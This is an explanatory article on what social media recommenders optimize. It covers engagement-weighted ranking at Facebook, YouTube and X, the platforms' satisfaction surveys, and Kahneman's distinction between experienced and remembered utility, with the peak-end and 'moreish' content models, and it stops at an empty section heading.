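# Experienced utility and satisfaction surveys as recommender objectives

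## What recommenders optimize and why platforms began to ask users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Recommenders arrange the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and the For You tab on X. Each draws on far more material than anyone could look at, so the order largely determines what people see. The large platforms have mostly ranked items by how likely they predict a user is to click, watch, like or share them. During the 2010s, Facebook and YouTube also began asking samples of users what they thought of an item and using the answers in ranking.

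Tracking clicks and asking users for ratings rest on different ideas of what makes an outcome good for someone. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which an observer infers from what the person chooses, such as which videos they click. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person while they live through it, and platforms try to get closer to it by asking for a star rating after a video.

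### How a feed is ranked

Facebook (2021) explained its system through an imaginary user, Juan. Since Juan last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, another has posted a video of her morning run, a Page he follows has shared an article about the Milky Way, and his cooking group has posted four new sourdough recipes. The system gathers everything Juan is eligible to see, more than 1,000 posts a day for an average user, and adds older posts he hasn't seen. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each remaining post, among other actions. The system combines these estimates into a single ranking score and sorts the posts by it. A final pass applies rules about variety so that Juan doesn't see several videos in a row.

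The ranking score is a weighted sum. In Facebook's notation, for post *i*, viewer *j* and time *t*:

V<sub>ijt</sub> = w<sub>ijt1</sub>Y<sub>ijt1</sub> + w<sub>ijt2</sub>Y<sub>ijt2</sub> + … + w<sub>ijtk</sub>Y<sub>ijtk</sub>

Each Y is one prediction, such as the probability of a like, and each w is the weight on that prediction. The weights can vary from person to person, since some people express themselves by liking and others by commenting. An action that Juan almost never takes has little effect on his feed, because its predicted probability is close to zero.

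Companies seldom publish the weights, but X has released code for its For You feed. X says the final score is a weighted combination of engagement predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports about sixty predictions per post in the 2026 code, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and minus 234 for a report to moderators. These figures call for some caution because they come from a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code.

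These weights multiply probabilities. In a made-up example, a user has a 20% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so its score from likes and replies is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A second post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225. The second post ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports the second post, its score drops by 0.234, to just below zero.

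The order also depends on how much weight the platform gives each predicted action, such as a reply or a like. Platforms often look for the weights that would maximize retention, meaning whether users come back. But there is no agreed way to find these weights, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

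The general design has lasted. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, the system still gathers posts, cuts them to about 500, makes predictions and sorts the posts by a score. The system for short videos keeps only 10 to 100, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*.

### What a platform can measure

Cunningham and colleagues sort signals by where they come from. Engagement is anything a user does with an item, including how many seconds they spend on it. A quality score describes the item and is the same for every user, like a spam score or a rating of how informative an article is. User controls are buttons and settings that change what the feed will show in future, such as "block this user". An item survey asks about one post or video. A user survey asks about a whole session, the platform or the person's life. In 2023, YouTube ran a user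 survey that asked viewers which problems they had met on the homepage that day, and one of the options was too many "clickbait" videos.

Engagement, controls and surveys can be hard to tell apart. The workshop counted a "like" as engagement rather than a control, because other people can see it and it does not directly set what the feed shows. Platforms have used the wording "see more" and "see less" for both controls and surveys. These two differ in who gets to answer. A control is available to everyone all the time, though on most platforms only a few per cent of users touch any control other than the follow button. For an item survey, the platform picks the user and the item, normally at random.

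Surveying randomly selected users gives the platform very few answers compared with its billions of clicks, but it removes a distortion. A small share of users produces most of the engagement, so behavioural data over-represent heavy users, and people can game both engagement and controls by acting together. Survey questions can also clarify what a click means. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may be responding to the ceremony, the artist or her dress.

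### What "the objective" refers to

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement", which can mean several things. The highest-level objective is a company goal, such as revenue or the number of people who use the service each day. Teams may have their own goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. The test for launching a single change is usually an A/B test of one or two weeks, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. The lowest-level objectives are the terms in the ranking score itself.

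A ranking change can affect watch time differently in the short and long term. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. Had YouTube relied on a two-week launch test of watch time alone, it would have rejected a change that later raised watch time.

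Surveys can enter at any of these points. Two platforms at the workshop used user surveys to evaluate launches, and five of the seven said they were already using models to predict answers to item surveys. Facebook's 2021 account of Juan's feed describes another use, in which the company asked people which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to guide the weights on likes, comments and shares. Surveys could then influence a feed even if every term in its ranking score was still a prediction of behaviour.

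A company can set a target for hours of use and also include satisfaction in its ranking score, so evidence about one, including executives' testimony, does not settle the other. Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reported that when the plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with a company goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the same court that his company once set goals for time spent but later dropped them. The lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends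 Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*.

### Facebook's surveys

Platforms had good commercial reasons to rank by engagement. In 2020 experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a mostly newest-first feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The comparison was with the full production ranking, which uses much besides engagement predictions. But people also engaged heavily with some items they said they did not want. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules get more engagement on average, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them.

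Facebook had already met the problem with viral hoaxes, which collected comments and reshares that the ranking system treated as signs of interest. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) described a correction for exceptional cases. Facebook would show people two stories and ask which they would rather see. If a significant number preferred other posts to a particular viral one, Facebook might rank it lower.

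In February 2016, Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* described a Facebook panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day, and a separate daily survey of tens of thousands of people around the world. The survey asked people to give each story one to five stars for how much they had wanted to see it. People reported a better experience when the top stories were ones they were likely both to rate highly and to engage with, and Facebook began to rank on the two probabilities together. The survey ratings therefore supplemented engagement from the beginning. The survey also asked how much people had wanted to see a story, which is different from how they felt when they read it.

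The better-known question, "Is this post worth your time?", dates from 2019. According to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), Facebook applied the answers to links in May of that year and to photos and videos in August. The company looked for signs that someone would find a link worthwhile and combined them with the type of post, its author and the engagement it had received. Engagement was thus still used, but as evidence of what a person would say if asked. Facebook also asked people to name their closest friends, then looked for patterns that went with the answers, such as appearing in the same photos. It later asked similar questions about Pages and groups. In July 2020 the company added surveys about content that people did not want to see.

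In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (April 2021), Gupta announced that Facebook would test further survey questions, asking whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or less of a topic such as cooking or politics. Facebook would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. Gupta argued that surveys give a fuller picture than likes and comments because people mostly answer them outside the moment of immediate reaction. Facebook would still use engagement as one signal among many.

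It is hard to tell from outside how much of this survives. Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that some of its predictions came from behaviour and some from survey feedback. An undated Meta explanation of Feed ranking, still online, mentions over 100 prediction models and lists among its predictions the chance that a user will find a post worth their time. That prediction is in the second of three groups, after clicking, sharing and time spent viewing. The June 2026 description of the Facebook feed names no survey prediction. Neither does Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers posts from accounts a user does not follow and lists viewing time, shares and screenshots, among other things.

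Both documents list only some of the significant predictions, so the question's absence does not prove that Meta has dropped it. "Worth your time" dates from 2019, and its present role in the main feed is unknown. Surveys are in use on Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on survey answers about users' interests is now one input to ranking there.

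### YouTube: from clicks to valued watchtime

YouTube has twice changed the measure its recommender optimizes, as Goodrow describes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The early recommender optimized for clicks, but by 2011 the company had noticed that a click did not mean that anyone had watched the video. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another and finds the same. A system that optimizes for clicks counts both as successes, even though the fan was disappointed each time.

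In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations, and by its own figure, views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube (2012) announced the policy to video makers on 6 September. The system would now favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. YouTube argued that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and that it would bring video makers more revenue. The company was still inferring happiness from behaviour, but now used watch time instead of clicks as the evidence.

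Goodrow's 2021 post gives up that inference. Not all watch time is equal, Goodrow wrote, and admitted to staying up late over random videos when there was a language to learn or a recipe to practise. YouTube's answer was "valued watchtime". It asked viewers to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars, and counted the time only if the rating was four or five. If *t* is the time spent on a video and *r* its rating:

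valued watchtime = sum of *t* over all videos with *r* ≥ 4

A viewer who spends ten minutes on a three-star video and four minutes on a five-star one has fourteen minutes of watch time and four of valued watchtime. An hour of three-star video counts no more than an hour of one-star video. The survey only filters watch time, so length still matters. An hour-long video with four stars contributes ten times as much as a six-minute video with five. Since most viewers never rate most videos, YouTube trained a model to estimate the survey answers they would have given. Goodrow gave no date for the change, but YouTube was surveying viewers about individual videos by 2018.

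High ratings did not guarantee a recommendation either. Goodrow observed that some viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it. Human evaluators judge whether such material is inaccurate, misleading or harmful. Models extend their judgements to the rest of the site, and the resulting quality scores can override clicks, watch time and surveys.

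YouTube's help pages now describe the aim more broadly. YouTube tells video makers that its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. Its page for viewers still lists satisfaction surveys as a primary signal, along with watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes. Neither page uses the term "valued watchtime" or mentions a four-star threshold, so that formula is best read as the practice YouTube described in 2021.

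## Choosing which kind of utility to measure

When YouTube asks viewers to rate a video they have watched, they answer from memory. Their answers may not match how the video felt as it played, and neither may match what their clicks suggest. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives these quantities separate names and works out how they relate. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, but economists later used the word for decision utility, which is inferred from people's choices. They argued that nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and that nobody needs to, because rational people will choose whatever feels best. The paper rejects both arguments.

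### The kinds of utility

Their opening example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one normal and one that gives an electric shock whenever the patient takes out the toast. The patient gasps and pulls back, but by the next morning has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters. The two toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities, so an economist who saw only the patient's choices would not learn that one of them hurts.

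Experienced utility can be measured in more than one way. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, reported at that moment. Total utility is instant utility added up over an episode, such as a medical procedure or an evening on an app. Remembered utility is a person's later judgement of how good or bad the episode was. Predicted utility is a person's forecast of how an outcome will feel.

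Suppose someone opens a video app, expects a video to be funny because of its thumbnail (predicted utility), and picks it over the others (decision utility). The video is dull for five minutes and hilarious for the last thirty seconds, which gives a long run of low instant utilities and a few high ones. An hour later, the person remembers it as a good video (remembered utility). The person never reports the total utility, so an analyst has to calculate it from the instant utilities, and the rules for doing so need a justification.

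From the start, Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory to cases where someone has already judged that felt experience is a relevant way to evaluate the outcome. They did not think felt experience was relevant to evaluating everything people care about.

### When moments add up

The analyst starts from a utility profile, which gives the level of instant utility at every point in an episode. The theory works only if people can tell which of two moments felt better and can recognize a neutral moment, one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The scale must also mean the same thing in every episode being compared. Kahneman and colleagues likened pleasure to temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, after a while neither hand feels hot or cold. The water temperatures still differ, but the neutral feeling is the same for both hands,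 so it can serve as a zero.

The paper then states its conditions as axioms. The first three are:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any point never lowers total utility.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

Given some technical assumptions, such as continuity, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the quantity

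U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and the integral runs over the episode. The nondecreasing function v converts each report into a value and gives a neutral moment the value zero.

The proof divides time into equal intervals. The third axiom means that the ranking of two versions of a stretch of time does not depend on what comes before or after it. An earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then allows the value of the whole period to be written as a sum with one term per interval. By the first axiom, a pleasant interval followed by neutral time is worth the same as neutral time followed by the pleasant interval, so the same function must apply to every interval. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the sum becomes an integral.

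The function v is needed because people may only be able to rank moments. Someone who reports +4 at one moment and +2 at another felt better at the first, but may not have felt twice as good. A fourth axiom removes this uncertainty by requiring that adding the same amount of instant utility to two episodes, for the same length of time, doesn't change which one is better. With this axiom and the first two, v drops out and total utility ranks episodes by the integral of instant utility itself, the area under the curve. To call one episode twice as good as another, rather than just better, the analyst must also assume that the total utility of two episodes joined together is the sum of their separate totals.

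So the order of events has no effect on total utility. Only the time spent at each level counts, and an hour tomorrow counts as much as an hour today. Kahneman and colleagues defended this by arguing that total utility, unlike a decision, is not tied to a particular point in time. They added that discounting the future favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

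### What people remember

If people's memories followed these rules, a platform could simply ask users afterwards. In one of the experiments that cast doubt on whether they do, described by Kahneman and colleagues, Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen plotless film clips. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, and each viewer saw the short versions of half the clips and the long versions of the rest. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt as they watched, then rated each clip as a whole.

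The best predictor of the later rating was the average of two moments, the most intense one and the one near the end. Its correlation with the rating was 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. When the researchers held this average constant, the correlation between the rating and the clip's length was close to zero. The reliance on two moments is called the peak-end rule, and the indifference to length is called duration neglect. In a second experiment, viewers ranked the clips for a compilation tape, with instructions to minimize the tape's overall unpleasantness. Length had no effect on their rankings, even though a long unpleasant clip would add more unpleasantness than a short one.

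Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients at a Toronto hospital having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, but their length varied a great deal. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration.

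*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reported a trial with 682 patients that changed how the procedure ended. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final three minutes than the other patients did (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and about the same pain earlier on. Afterwards they rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9 out of ten.

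The effect on behaviour was weaker. Over a median follow-up of about five years, 53% of the extended group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

The same trial also gives a reason to be cautious about the peak-end rule. Patients' average pain over the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.56 with their later rating, compared with 0.44 for pain at the worst moment and 0.33 for pain in the final three minutes. Combining peak and final pain would give a correlation of at most 0.55 if the two were unrelated, and less if they tended to rise together. Duration again had almost no bearing on the rating, with a correlation of 0.10. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore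 stronger than the evidence that people remember only the peak and the end. Patients seem to have remembered some kind of average of the pain's intensity and largely ignored how long it lasted.

### From memory to choice

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) used a cold-water experiment to test whether people would act on such a memory. They paid 32 male students $10 each for an hour-long session. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. They all expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

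Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one would have meant less pain. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute more. Students who had felt the water getting less painful were more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

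Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use the knowledge. They also tended to say, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and been less cold at its worst. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." People do take length into account when they can see it. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared a long and a short series of pain ratings directly almost always picked the short one, but they mostly followed the peak-end rule when they judged such series one at a time.

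This is the main reason Kahneman and colleagues distrusted choices as evidence of experience. A person can learn from experience only by remembering it. If the memory is distorted, the person may keep choosing the worse option, and an observer who infers utility from those choices will repeat the mistake. In another experiment, people chose between ten seconds of a loud, unpleasant noise and the same ten seconds followed by four seconds of quieter noise. They preferred to repeat the longer noise, and this did not change over ten decisions.

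People also make errors when they predict how they will feel. In one study, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or hearing it. People also tend to judge a lasting state by the moment it begins. They overestimate how miserable paraplegics are, perhaps because they picture the accident rather than an ordinary day years later.

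All this applies to clicks, which depend on a prediction, a memory of similar videos, or both. The tennis fan misled by a Wimbledon thumbnail predicted badly. Someone who returns each night to an app that was mostly boring the night before may remember that time as more enjoyable than it was.

### Three invented sessions

The made-up numbers below show what can happen when a user rates a whole session from memory. Zero represents a neutral moment.

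| Session | What the user feels | Total utility | Average per minute | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes at +3 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 40 minutes at −1, then 1 minute at +4 | −36 | −0.9 | 4 |
| C | 60 minutes at +1 | 60 | 1 | 1 |

By total utility, A is far better than B. B's forty slightly unpleasant minutes subtract 40, and its final minute adds only 4. But that last minute is both B's peak and its end, so a user whose memory followed the peak-end rule would rate B above A. A platform that trained its recommender on such answers would reward strong endings regardless of what came before them.

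The comparison of A and B assumes that the numbers measure how much better one moment is than another. If they only rank moments, B's final minute might be worth far more than its +4 suggests, though it would have to be more than forty times as good as each earlier minute was bad for B to come out positive overall. The comparison also assumes that the peak-end rule holds for sessions that mix pleasure and displeasure. Kahneman and colleagues pointed out that none of the episodes they reviewed mixed the two. All were short, and the people in them were passive. If users instead remember something closer to the average, as the colonoscopy patients seem to have done, they will correctly rate A above B.

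An error remains in either case. Session C has twice the total utility of A, but both the average and the peak-end rule rank it below A because neither accounts for session length.

The total utility of a session does not account for what the session displaced, so C's higher total does not show that platforms should aim for longer sessions. Comparing the totals of A and C treats the fifty minutes that A leaves free as neutral, by the first axiom. If the user spends them talking to a friend at +2, the hour that began with session A is worth 130, and the hour of session C is worth 60.

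### When the platform asks

What an item survey measures depends partly on when the question appears. A pop-up in the middle of a video that asks how the viewer feels right now comes closest to measuring instant utility, but it records only one moment and interrupts the experience. In the laboratory, reporting feelings as they happened made little or no difference to how people later judged an episode, but participants reported their feelings with a knob under one hand, which is less intrusive than a pop-up. If the pop-up instead asks how good the video has been so far, the viewer has to look back, so the answer measures remembered utility.

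A question asked right after a video also measures remembered utility, while the ending is still fresh. The answer can differ from the experience much more after a forty-minute video than after a fifteen-second clip, because the clip leaves little to forget or distort. The kind of utility measured also depends on the question's content. Facebook's 2016 question about how much people had wanted to see a story, for example, seems closer to decision utility than to either kind of experienced utility.

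Asking the next day does not remove the bias. The colonoscopy patients rated the procedure both immediately and a month later, and Kahneman and colleagues reported in 1993 that the worst and final moments predicted their later judgements well. A later answer can also reflect what happened after the video, such as whether the recipe worked or how tired the viewer is after staying up to watch. Those consequences may matter more than the viewing did, but they are not part of how the video felt. The viewer may also have forgotten the video by then.

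### Why item answers need not add up

Users' ratings of each video aren't enough to tell a platform the value of a session. Duration is the easiest problem to fix. Kahneman and colleagues suggested asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average, then combining the two. A platform already has the duration in its logs. YouTube's valued watchtime also accounts for duration, but more crudely, because low-rated videos add nothing and unpleasant viewing never lowers the total.

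Most rating scales also lack a clear zero. Suppose one session has ten three-star videos and another of the same length has five five-star videos. The first session has the higher total, 30 stars to 25. But if users give three stars to a video that leaves them indifferent, the first session is worth nothing and the second is worth ten points, two for each video. The platform can't tell which session was better without knowing which rating is neutral.

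Context is harder to deal with. Food stops being pleasant once a person has had enough, and the same may be true of a sixth cooking video in a row. Kahneman and colleagues agreed that the value of an activity depends on what came before it. Someone who played tennis all morning would get more from an afternoon of reading than from a strenuous walk, but the opposite might be true for someone who spent the morning at a computer. They dealt with this by adding up feelings instead of activities, since a report made during the afternoon already reflects the morning. A recommender can't easily do the same, because it uses a rating learned in one context to decide whether to show the item in another, to someone in a different mood.

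Item surveys also don't measure the user's experience between items. A user who spends ten minutes scrolling past posts in irritation may still give five stars to the only video they stopped to watch.

### Sampling moments and reconstructing days

Psychologists can come closer to measuring total utility with experience sampling, in which people carry a device that prompts them at various times of day to report how they feel and what they are doing. The National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) describes a typical study as lasting about a week. If the prompts come at random, activities that take up more time receive more of them, so the method accounts for duration without anyone having to remember it. In session B, an average of 40 out of every 41 random prompts would come during the unpleasant part. Multiplying the average reported feeling by the length of the period gives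 an estimate of total utility.

Surveys that sample random moments give more weight to long items than surveys that sample random items. In a session of twenty fifteen-second clips and one forty-minute video, a prompt at a random moment will land in the long video 89% of the time, while a survey that picks an item at random will choose it about 5% of the time.

Experience sampling also has gaps. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* notes that the prompts catch only some of a person's moments, and that researchers assume these represent the rest fairly well. The method is also a burden, and few people would put up with a feed that interrupted them several times an evening with questions about their mood.

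The day reconstruction method, which Kahneman helped to develop, is less demanding for participants. They divide the previous day into episodes and report what they did and how they felt in each. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) introduced the method with 909 employed women and found that their reports closely matched established results from experience sampling. Participants recall one episode at a time, and their diary records how long each lasted, but a distorted memory of an episode can still affect its score.

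A closer test uses both methods on the same people. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* describes one by Dockray and colleagues, who followed 94 working women on work and leisure days. The two methods gave very similar patterns over the day, and average happiness was the same at almost every point. Correlations between a woman's scores on the two methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, after a correction for measurement error that raises such figures. These correlations are high enough for comparing groups, but at the lower end the methods still disagree a lot about individuals. The methods can also agree on average emotions but differ on how much those emotions fluctuate. When Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) began comparing the methods in 90 people aged 50 or over, in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics*, it was still unclear whether researchers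 could use them interchangeably to study how emotions change over time.

A platform could adapt day reconstruction fairly easily. It already logs what a user watched yesterday and for how long, so it could list the parts of the session in order, ask how each one felt, and multiply each answer by the logged time. This would estimate the session's total utility better than a star rating on one video, but it would require more effort from the user and probably produce far fewer answers.

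### Whether a session can have a score of its own

The methods so far assume that an episode's value can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Read (2024) doubts this in *Back to Kahneman*. Kahneman and his co-authors had said that their theory applies where a "separate value judgment" makes experience the relevant standard, and Read asks what would justify that judgement. First, the measure must capture everything the person feels. Colonoscopy patients reported pain, but may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Second, the episode must have what Read calls personal independence, meaning that it would add the same amount of utility to any life it was part of.

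The second requirement is very hard to meet. In Read's example, a party raises your spirits when the invitation arrives, while it is going on, and each time you remember it later. Measuring happiness only during the party misses the happiness before and after it. The analyst can measure for longer, but some effects will probably fall outside any period shorter than a whole life. Read could not think of any episode that was truly independent of the others, and tentatively concluded that a whole life may be the only thing we can score with confidence.

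Kahneman died in March 2024, several months before the article appeared, but the 1997 paper contains part of a reply, that the total adds up feelings rather than activities. Yesterday's party can make today's breakfast more pleasant without breaking the axioms, because the extra pleasure shows up in the report made at breakfast. Adding up the reports therefore still works, provided the record is complete. But a platform that wants to score a video or a session also has to work out how much of the pleasure at breakfast to credit to the party, and the reply doesn't provide a way to do that.

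Read's objection therefore weakens scores for single items more than it weakens comparisons between two versions of a feed. If a platform randomly assigns users to the versions and samples how they feel throughout the following weeks, it can compare the two groups without tracing any good or bad moment back to a particular video. The comparison would still miss effects that outlast the study.

### Kahneman's later view

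The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011) quotes Kahneman as saying that he had come to find his earlier view of happiness untenable. He had believed that "only experienced happiness matters" and that life satisfaction, meaning how people judge their life as a whole, was a fallible estimate of it. He now thought that happiness in the moment and satisfaction in retrospect were different things with different sources. Time with loved ones does most for happiness in the moment, whereas satisfaction comes mainly from conventional success, such as earning a lot or having a lasting marriage.

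Kahneman had moved away from his original position gradually. A chapter he wrote with Riis already treated experience and evaluation as distinct parts of well-being, but still gave experience priority where the two were closely correlated, on the grounds that people's usual mood is more likely to shape their view of their life than the other way round.

Kahneman had left the field by November 2018. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he explained that he had been interested in maximizing experience, but "this doesn't seem to be what people want to ..." He said they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads in very different directions. For example, seeing friends is among the most enjoyable things people do, yet they don't do more of it. Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to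 be happy* reports that he also argued that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons.

His reason is hard to reconcile with the 1997 paper, where he argued that what people choose is poor evidence of what will feel good to them, because they misremember past feelings and mispredict future ones. If so, when someone works late instead of seeing friends, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they care more about success than about happiness or are wrong about what will make them happy.

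The change also affects the choice of survey, because life satisfaction is a judgement about a whole life and only a user survey could measure it. An item survey covers one video, and averaging the answers would not show how someone judges their life. But Kahneman's later position is more favourable to remembered utility than his earlier one was. He said in the 2018 conversation that memories are all we get to keep of our experience. A user who looks back fondly on session B has misjudged how those 41 minutes felt, but the fond memory is real and may last much longer than the session did.

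## Checking whether use and felt value come apart online

Surveys are worth running only if engagement fails to capture something that users value. The cold-water trials showed that people sometimes choose what felt worse, but holding a hand in cold water is not much like scrolling through a feed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) worked out how people's use of a platform could fail to match the value they get from it. Other researchers have looked for this mismatch in tweets, news articles and whole platforms.

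### A model of users who keep scrolling

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the same conclusion would probably have been right. The platform in their model also aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

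In the model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. An impulsive system 1 and a system 2 that thinks ahead share control of the user's choices. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the current item makes system 1 want another, and the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

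At first, system 2 gets an average value of v from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and W is the value of that time.

A session therefore has two parts. While system 2 is interested, the user gets through 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. System 1 may then keep the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives the expected length of a session and its expected value to the user:

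Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected value is negative. The made-up feeds below all have v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |
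| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of nine items, but one is worth three times as much to the user as the other. A platform that knew only session length could not tell them apart. If it kept making the starting feed more moreish, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, at which point they would be worth nothing to the user. If it went further, the user would quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". The platform would have no warning, because engagement would have been rising until then.

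Moreish content isn't always bad, since what appeals to system 1 may also be better for system 2. If v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8, the value of a session rises until p is about 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.94. Engagement is therefore a good guide to a session's value only while p is below about 0.55.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must be more moreish, or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos might hold interest this way when one short video would have been enough. If the starting feed changed so that system 2 wanted ten items instead of five, but each was worth 1.5 instead of 3, sessions would double in length and halve in value without any influence from system 1. If no content is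 very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, ranking by engagement comes close to the best result for users.

These results depend on strong assumptions: items are independent of one another, the feed does not adapt during a session, and system 2 correctly forecasts the value of a session. Research on predicted utility suggests that people often can't do this, and a user who forecasts badly could keep coming back to sessions that are worse than no session at all. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so whatever system 1 gets from the chips isn't counted. "Value" in the model is therefore a considered judgement of worth, which could differ from experienced utility if people enjoy items they would rather not have seen.

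A platform could also apply the model to surveys by asking users how worthwhile each session was and comparing the answers with session length. Among long sessions, value should rise with length if q is greater than p, and fall if p is greater than q. But this test requires answers that reflect the total value of a session, and people tend to neglect duration when they look back. It may be safer to ask how much time users had wanted to spend. If they had wanted five items and the logs show nine, the four extra items imply that p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted use, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

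### Tweets people wanted and tweets they were shown

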